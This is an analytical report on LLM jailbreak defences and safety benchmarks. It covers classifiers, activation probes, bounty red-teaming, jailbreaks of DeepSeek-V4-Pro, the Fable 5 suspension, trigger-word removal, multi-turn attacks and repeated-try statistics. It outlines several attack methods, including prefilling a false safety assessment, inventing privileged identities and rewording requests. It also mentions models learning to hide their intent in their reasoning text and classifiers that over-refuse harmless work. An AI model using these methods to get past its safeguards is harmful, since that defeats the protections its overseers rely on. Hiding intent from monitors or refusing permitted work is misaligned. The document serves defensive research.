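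Refusal training alone may do little against people who are trying hard to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of prompts from a red-teaming programme at Anthropic. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained one to about 14%. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because the testers had reworded many of their questions until the answers were no longer harmful.

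Developers can also monitor the model's activations. A probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\phi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \phi_t + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed $\phi_t$ in order to write its answer, so the probe costs very little. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

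A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers generally have to retrain it for each new version. It may also miss kinds of harm that its training examples left out. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output. That seems plausible, but persuasive prompts sometimes reversed the internal harm signal in the open-weight models discussed earlier.

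Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check this text for signs of trouble. The reasoning sometimes reveals a plan that the answer conceals. But it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that some kinds of training could teach models to write innocent-looking reasoning. Checking so much text also takes computing time.

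### Checks on the answer and the account

An output classifier checks the answer, so the user's disguising of the question matters less. Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to classify unfinished text. If it flags the answer late, the user has already read the first part. An answer written in a private code may look harmless to a classifier that has no access to the question.

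Reviewing accounts afterwards can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as a long run of blocked attempts or one task spread over several accounts. Human reviewers are also better than software at judging borderline cases, but they are slow, and the attacker may already have what they wanted by the time a reviewer looks. Review also reduces users' privacy, since the company must keep conversations and let employees read some of them. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for instance, authorised employees assess some of the content that automatic filters flag.

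### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built a pair of classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need correct, detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their example, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has a $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten. They stress that this model is simplified. It treats the steps as independent, although a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next.

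The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests of each kind and answers to them. The team then used software to translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another model to invent new attacks. They added harmless text so that the classifiers would also learn what to let through. One classifier examines the user's input, while the other examines the output, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stopping the answer when the estimate passes a threshold.

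To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and the testers' own reports that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the bottom of that range.

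Testers submitted 113 reports. None showed the guarded model answering all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and nine showed it doing so for more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no tester succeeded on more than six questions, even across all their reports. Many of the best results came from rewording a question until little of its harmful purpose remained, or from getting very long answers that happened to collect points from the automatic grader. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

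The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would be unworkable for a popular chatbot. The test therefore shows that very strict classifiers can withstand a long attack, but it provides little evidence about usable ones.

Anthropic then trained a more lenient version, based on a smaller model and limited to chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% for Claude alone to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. Refusals rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures come from a static test of the lenient version, whereas red teamers spent their thousands of hours on the strict one.

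A week-long public test soon followed, in February 2025. Anyone could attack a system guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons and try to pass eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another came close. They mostly used familiar techniques, such as encodings and role-play.

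The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and says it would normally respond to users who repeatedly triggered them. But participants had only a week, and a real attacker doesn't have that limit.

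### The successor

In further tests, attackers defeated the older input and output classifiers by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or by having the model disguise its answer. Both attacks were easier because neither classifier examined the question and answer together.

Such disguises also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a disguise that does less damage.

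They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made attacks harder but raised the cost by half. To bring the cost down, they put a cheap classifier in front to examine all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. In the final system, a probe does the first check on all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges, the system combines two scores:

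$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In tests, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe and classifier agreed with each other less than two classifiers did, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes.

Training the probe took some care. The labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful answer can start with perfectly harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to distrust those sentences would block many innocent answers. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and then weight each position's contribution to the training error by

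$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe pays no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. The averaging keeps one odd word from blocking an answer.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

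| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table because the counts are small. If the final system were only as good as the two-stage one, testers would find 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no sign of improvement. If it were only as good as the old pair, the average would be 3.7, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The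 team also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

The one high-risk jailbreak for the final system took 30 hours to find, and an estimated 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attackers that skilled may not have spent long enough on the final system to find one.

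Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. They ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December without letting it block anything, so the 0.05% reflects what users really asked that month.

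### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and open weights

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a powerful open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made in plain words, on subjects from biological weapons to cyberattacks. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up of such requests. The researchers then tried three simple attacks, which succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain.

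The easiest of the three attacks was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model and took about 15 minutes. The second attack invented a privileged identity for the user and took about 45 minutes to develop. The third took about two and a half hours and inserted a false safety assessment at the start of the model's own reply, where safety training tends to have most of its effect. The second and third attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, unlike Claude Opus 4 under the elaborate disguises.

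These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the testers used different questions and definitions of success. But the gap between minutes and dozens of hours is too large for those differences to explain. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official service, so any classifiers the company may have put around the model didn't stop them.

DeepSeek could still add classifiers to its own service, but those would only affect people who use it. An input or output classifier is a separate program, and someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. They don't need an account, so nobody can check their identity, review their history or ban them. Another company that offers the model online can add guards for its customers, but an adversarial user can go elsewhere.

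When a developer releases a model's weights, its refusal training comes with them, but the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples sometimes undid it. The developer can publish a new version with better refusals, but people can still use the old copies, and existing jailbreaks still work on them.

The remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its training data. This protection is still there when someone downloads the weights. But filtering also removes some useful knowledge, and it can fail, because a model may work out a dangerous method from harmless facts, and a user can supply the missing material in the prompt or through further training. Open weights benefit research and people who want to control their own software, but developers who publish them can't count on any guard that runs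 outside the model.

### Missed attacks and false positives

Even on a company's own servers, every classifier needs a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the blocked requests can be innocent.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each day it then makes

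$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950 \text{ catches} \qquad 0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}000 \approx 50{,}000 \text{ false positives}$$

Only about one in 54 blocked requests is harmful. If the company closed the account behind every blocked request, nearly all of those accounts would belong to innocent people. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05%, while catching the same share of harmful requests, would leave about 5,000 wrongly blocked requests, and about one in six blocked requests would be harmful. A system as strict as Anthropic's prototype would refuse more than 4 million requests a day.

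The figure of 50 missed harmful requests in this example holds only if people give up when the classifier blocks them. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user would have a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises the subject will probably recognise it again in other words, and a user who learns from each failure may improve. But fourteen blocked requests in a row leave a record that most innocent users don't produce, so a review of accounts can pick out the persistent attacker from the 50,000.

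False positives also affect some users more than others. A filter for chemical weapons rarely affects someone planning a holiday, but it may interrupt a chemist every day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, even when both were set to refuse the same share of general conversations. The average false positive rate can therefore be low even when the rate is high for the people with the best reasons to ask.

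### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this trade-off in public in June 2026. On June 9 it released two versions of the same model, which it describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

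Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort computer security requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. The classifiers are meant to block the first two. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water supplies, according to a later Anthropic post. High-risk uses include penetration testing, writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness), and finding weaknesses that other widely available models would miss. Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find is low-risk, and Anthropic would prefer to allow it but blocks a large share anyway. Debugging and fixing known weaknesses are benign.

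Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and a plain request for an exploit scores 90. If the threshold is 70, a disguise that lowers the score by 25 points gets the request through. If the threshold is 40, the same disguise fails, and it only helps with requests that would have scored below 65, which are mostly doubtful or harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks honest requests that score between 40 and 70. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users complained from the start about how restrictive the model was.

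Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the officials.

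On June 12, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal directive came at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specifics either. The ban on foreign nationals extended to Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

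The government feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to reach the abilities behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

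Anthropic replied that weaker models produced the same results. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The company concluded that the technique had breached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask and that the government's response was out of proportion.

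Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker very little. They don't fully answer the government's concern, because a technique that gets ordinary outputs past a classifier might also work for dangerous ones. Anthropic says this one did not, but outsiders would need the prompts and the model to check that claim. The government published no evidence of greater danger. Either side would have found it hard to settle the matter in an afternoon, and the industry had no common standard for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale.

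On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so the decision doesn't show that officials accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak.

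Anthropic had also trained a new classifier during the suspension. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the output may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

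The 99% figure applies to one known technique, which Anthropic could train against, so it is weak evidence about new ones. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence. It reports that static attacks in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and estimates that an attacker using the same tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

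Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging, but hasn't said how many more. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a false positive does less harm because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If its own safeguards allow the request, both defenders and attackers blocked by Fable 5 may get the same help from Opus 4.8.

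## Why benchmarks without adversarial users overstate safety

Suppose the pharmacy chain is choosing a model for its assistant. One developer reports that its model gave unsafe responses to only 1% of the prompts in a well-known safety benchmark, and the chain's managers conclude that the assistant will be safe on their website. The argument that they have overestimated its safety runs as follows:

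1. A benchmark score estimates how often a system fails on prompts like the benchmark's own.
2. Adversarial users choose other prompts, and keep choosing until something works.
3. Systems fail more often on the prompts those users choose.
4. People read the score as a statement about how the system will behave in deployment.

If all this is true, a score from a benchmark without adversarial users overstates safety wherever such users are present. The hardest part to establish is how much more often systems fail under attack. Measured differences in failure rates range from a few percentage points to more than 80.

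### What a score estimates

A benchmark score can be a rough estimate even of failures on the kind of prompt it tests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that the usual jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on new prompts of the same kind is 41.7% to 58.3%. Researchers short of computing power often test on a subset of 40 or 50 prompts. The uncertainty about real use is probably much larger, because real prompts may not resemble the simple ones in the dataset.

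Many benchmark prompts also repeat each other. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity between every pair of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Over 45% were nearly identical to at least one other prompt, and over 11% were almost exact copies. By a looser standard, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another popular set, had less duplication than AdvBench but still over four times as many duplicates as a matching sample of mathematics problems.

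Repetition makes the sample smaller than it looks. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates and had 207 left. If a model treats all versions of a request alike, then the 520 results contain no more information than 207 would, and the margin of error is at least

$$\sqrt{520/207} \approx 1.6$$

times as wide as a calculation based on 520 prompts suggests. Repeated requests also count several times in the average, so a model gets credit again and again for refusing the same thing.

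Developers can also train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident. Maple and colleagues warn that this raises scores without making a system more robust, so they keep the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark secret. But the attacks are built on plain requests from a public practice set, and some systems may have been trained on those requests.

Developers can overfit to attacks as well as to requests. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained against one automated attack that tries to make the model begin its reply with prepared words. R2D2 resisted other attacks with the same aim fairly well, but it remained vulnerable to one in which a language model rewrites the prompt. A benchmark made up only of the first kind of attack would have overstated R2D2's safety.

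Safety results also depend on test settings. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable setups, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Most tests also have the model always pick its most probable next token, whereas deployed chatbots usually pick partly at random. Research that Beyer and colleagues cite found that models that look robust in such tests can still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time under realistic settings.

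### How attackers write

Golchin and Wetter identified the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench to see how benchmark prompts differ from real attacks. Expressions such as "commit identity theft", "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions" appeared repeatedly. They call these "triggering cues", meaning words with openly negative or sensitive associations, either alone or in the context of a harmful request. They argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way, because it makes a refusal more likely.

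This is plausible, but Golchin and Wetter did not compare the datasets with a sample of real attacks. The best-documented attackers fit their description. For example, GTG-1002's operators passed their hacking off as defensive testing. But some people presumably type a blunt request first, and benchmarks of blunt requests measure the responses those people get.

The argument depends only on the claim that users who persist after a refusal change what they write, not on how people phrase a first attempt. For adversarial users, that claim is close to true by definition.

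### Harmful requests without the alarm words

Golchin and Wetter then tested how much the triggering cues matter. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove the cues but keep the harmful aim, then sent both versions to ten models. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the answer was unsafe and practical enough to use. The table gives the mean success rates, in per cent.

| Dataset | Requests used | Original wording | Without the cues |
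|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86 | 87.54 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55 | 79.10 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54 | 88.06 |

Golchin and Wetter developed the rewriting using only AdvBench and HarmBench, so the result for StrongREJECT, a third set of harmful requests, suggests the effect doesn't depend on quirks of those two. The effect was also similar for every model. On AdvBench, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 1.93% to 82.61% and GPT-4o's from 0% to 81.18%. Without the cues, every model's rate was at least 70% on all three datasets.

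These figures would mean little if rewriting had changed the harm being requested. To guard against this, GPT-4o described the harm behind each original request, and the judge rated the answer against that description. An answer to a harmless question was supposed to get a safer rating. This check is weaker because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so the same misreading of a request could affect both steps.

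Three human experts checked 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with their majority on whether a response was unsafe in 90% of cases, and on whether it was practical in 94%. The experts agreed with one another less often, in 82% and 77% of cases respectively. But Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that most of the responses fell into one class. A judge that gave every response the most common label might therefore have scored nearly as well. Also, 100 responses is a small sample for ten models and three datasets.

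Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain a change this large. Even if a quarter of the successes on AdvBench were misjudged, the success rate would be about 66%, compared with under 4% for the original wording.

Golchin and Wetter's result is better supported than their explanation of it. They conclude that refusals depend largely on the alarm words and much less on the harmful intent. But the rewriting changed more than those words, and they didn't test requests that kept the alarm words and made only the other changes. Perhaps the models also had trouble recognising harm in a more abstract request. Either way, a model's score on the original requests was almost no help in predicting how it would handle the rewritten ones.

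Several of the ten models were already old when the paper appeared, and Golchin and Wetter shared their findings with the developers, so the same rewriting may work less well on newer systems. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing models and so has an interest in showing that existing datasets are poor. Anyone can easily check the duplicates, since the datasets are public.

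### Known attacks on eight open-weight systems

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measures how much known attack techniques raise the rate of unsafe responses, a difference called the resilience gap. It uses the same requests, judge and definition of harm with and without the attacks, so any gap should be due to the attacks.

The average gap of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%, covers 11 attacks. Maple and colleagues prepared a twelfth but left it out because the judge couldn't handle the responses. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that models have become safer.

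Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses most on the subjects where the rate for plain requests was lowest. It rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. For sexual content, it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The rates for plain requests varied widely between subjects, but under attack all 11 were between about 15% and 23%. With only 24 requests per subject, some of this is chance, but the pattern makes sense, because a low rate on plain requests means that a system usually refuses them, and a jailbreak removes refusals.

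#### Why three gaps were negative

The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, so it must average roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they did better under attack.

These systems may have been refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak, which would not protect them against requests disguised in new ways. Maple and colleagues can't yet rule out other explanations. A system may fail to decode or follow a disguised request and so produce something harmless, or the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer and mark it safe. Neither failure is a defence.

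A model can have a negative resilience gap and still be easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a negative gap, but three simple jailbreaks from FAR.AI defeated it almost every time. The two teams used different requests and definitions of success, but that can't explain such a large disagreement. The resilience gap is an average over a fixed list of attacks, while an adversarial user needs only one that works. That user can also send the plain request, so having more attacks to choose from can never make their best option worse.

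#### What the judge got wrong

To check the judge, Maple and colleagues collected 859 responses to attacks and had people label them. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. One reviewer labelled the rest. The judge passed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe.

Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If a share $t$ of all responses were really unsafe, the judge would report an unsafe rate of

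$$0.836\,t + 0.379\,(1-t) = 0.379 + 0.457\,t$$

This is at least 37.9%, even if every response is safe, but the judge's figure under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than typical benchmark responses, many of which may have been clear refusals.

The judge's true error rate in the benchmark is therefore unknown, which matters because the gap is small. If the judge wrongly flagged safe responses about 8 percentage points more often under attack than for plain requests, that would account for the whole gap. The judge could also have missed unsafe answers, particularly encoded ones, which would make the measured gap too small. The rise for violent crime is about twice the average and harder to attribute to judge error, but the overall figure of 7.57 percentage points is only a rough estimate.

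#### What the attacks leave out

The attacker in the MLCommons benchmark sends one message in a fresh conversation and never learns from the reply. The benchmark uses only existing attacks, some of them several years old. The team could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the original papers, partly because newer models had become less susceptible. The test also leaves out images and tools. It gives a good idea of how well a system copes with techniques that developers have had time to study. Coping with those is necessary for resisting someone who looks for new ones, but it is not sufficient.

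### Why the two results are so far apart

Removing the alarm words raised the success rate on AdvBench by about 84 points, while the MLCommons attacks raised unsafe responses by fewer than 8. Much of the difference comes from what each average includes. For MLCommons, Maple and colleagues averaged over strong and weak attacks. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap a request in a particular structure 32.8%, but encodings and several other kinds produced them only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Golchin and Wetter used a single method, in which a capable model rewrote every request.

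The two studies also had different baselines. MLCommons chose requests that had already drawn some unsafe responses, so its baseline was fairly high, at 11.08%, and the attacks had less room to raise it. The other study's baseline was 3.86%, so this accounts for only a few points of the difference in results.

The two studies tested few of the same systems. Qwen 2.5 7B is in both, but the near-zero average for the five larger MLCommons systems lowers the overall gap. The judges also apply different standards. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that success rates for particular attacks differed by up to 25% between them.

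The studies therefore estimate how well two different attackers would do. Someone who picks a well-known technique more or less at random might do about as well as the MLCommons average. Someone who has a capable model rewrite each request might come closer to Golchin and Wetter's figures. Such models are easy to get, so the second attacker needs hardly more skill than the first. However, the higher figures come from a single study with one judge.

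### Longer conversations

Single messages also leave out what happens when a user continues the conversation after a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report tests of 15 closed models at Cisco, a company that sells security products. They compared 2,006 single-turn prompts per model with a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Success rates for some of the models were, in per cent:

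| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often in conversation as on single prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 five times as often. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn failure rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amazon's three Nova models, however, had multi-turn failure rates 26 to 35 percentage points lower than their single-turn rates.

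The Nova results are evidence against a simple rule that conversation makes attacks more effective, but they may also reflect how Cisco built the tests. The team chose to include single-turn prompts that were already known to work well, so the left-hand column covers strong attacks rather than plain requests. The two tests also seem to cover different subjects, which may explain some of the difference between the columns. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice caused the most single-turn failures, while the multi-turn categories included murder, branded content and extraction of the system prompt.

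Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and system prompts a finished product would have, and they used Cisco's existing success labels without rechecking them. Cisco gains if companies worry about AI security, which calls for some caution, but that doesn't explain why its results favour some developers so strongly over others. The safest conclusion is that single-turn results predict multi-turn results poorly. A buyer who compared GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite on single prompts would pick GPT-5.4, even though it failed about three times as often in longer conversations.

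A single technique can also raise the average. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make payments that its user had not permitted. For attacks using forged receipts, unauthorised payments rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn ones. For five other kinds of attack combined, they rose only from 9 in about 34,500 attempts to 18 in about 32,700. Nearly all the increase came from forged receipts, so the combined figures alone could wrongly suggest that long conversations weaken the agent in general.

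Comparing results between studies is even harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, declines to compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their requests, judges, turn limits and rules for when to stop. A test that allows 20 turns gives the attacker more chances than one that allows five.

### A thousand tries

Persistence also helps an attacker who learns nothing. If each try has the same independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

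$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is about 63%. A test that sends 264 prompts to such a system once each has a 77% chance of finding no failures, even though most people who tried 1,000 times would succeed. Software that sends several requests a second, as GTG-1002's did, can make 1,000 tries in a few minutes, unless the developer limits the rate or closes the account.

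Sometimes an attacker can succeed just by repeating the same prompt. Beyer and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which the share of successful attacks kept rising as researchers did this.

#### When the tries are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of success on each try. Suppose instead that 1% of harmful requests have a 10% chance and the other 99% have none. The average success rate is still 0.1% per try. But after 1,000 tries, attackers will have succeeded on nearly all of the vulnerable requests and no others, so the overall success rate is about 1%.

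If $p$ varies from request to request, the formula becomes

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests. This is never higher than the result of putting the average $p$ into the simple formula. Variation between requests therefore makes repeated tries less effective overall than the simple calculation suggests, though more effective for the vulnerable requests.

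Golchin and Wetter's data show the effect. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the failed requests again, using the earlier failures as feedback. On HarmBench, 79.10% of requests succeeded in the first round. If each later rewrite had had the same independent chance of success, 95.6% would have succeeded after two rounds and practically all after five. The actual figures were 84.65% and 91.60%. Only about a quarter of the requests that failed in the first round succeeded in the second, so the requests left after the first round were harder.

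Some of that rise may not be real. Beyer and colleagues point out that every extra try gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge made this mistake 5% of the time, independently in each round, then after five rounds it would have recorded a success for about 23% of the requests that actually failed every time.

A short test can underestimate an attacker who improves with practice. Imagine a user whose first try has a 0.001% chance of success and whose chance rises by the same amount with each try, reaching 1% on the thousandth. This user has about a 5% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, compared with nearly 10% for someone with a constant 0.1% chance per try. Within 1,000 tries, the learner's chance of succeeding is about 99%, higher than the other user's, so a test that stopped at 100 tries would wrongly rank the learner as the lesser threat.

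#### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can't send as many prompts as the public will, so they have to estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to show up in a test. They can estimate each prompt's chance of failure separately, for example by sampling many responses to it, and then study the prompts with the highest chances. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. An average failure rate isn't enough because it doesn't distinguish a small risk on every request from a large risk on a few.

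Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts, and the most dangerous one produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. They also notice that each time the rate of harmful answers doubles, half as many prompts reach it. If that pattern continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about 10% of the time. If the number of prompts instead falls by three quarters with each doubling, that rate will be only about 1%. A small error about the pattern therefore greatly changes the forecast.

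Such a forecast also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, which grows without changing much in kind. Adversarial users don't pick prompts at random, so they can find dangerous ones much sooner than the forecast predicts, or find a kind the testers never sampled.

### How people read the scores

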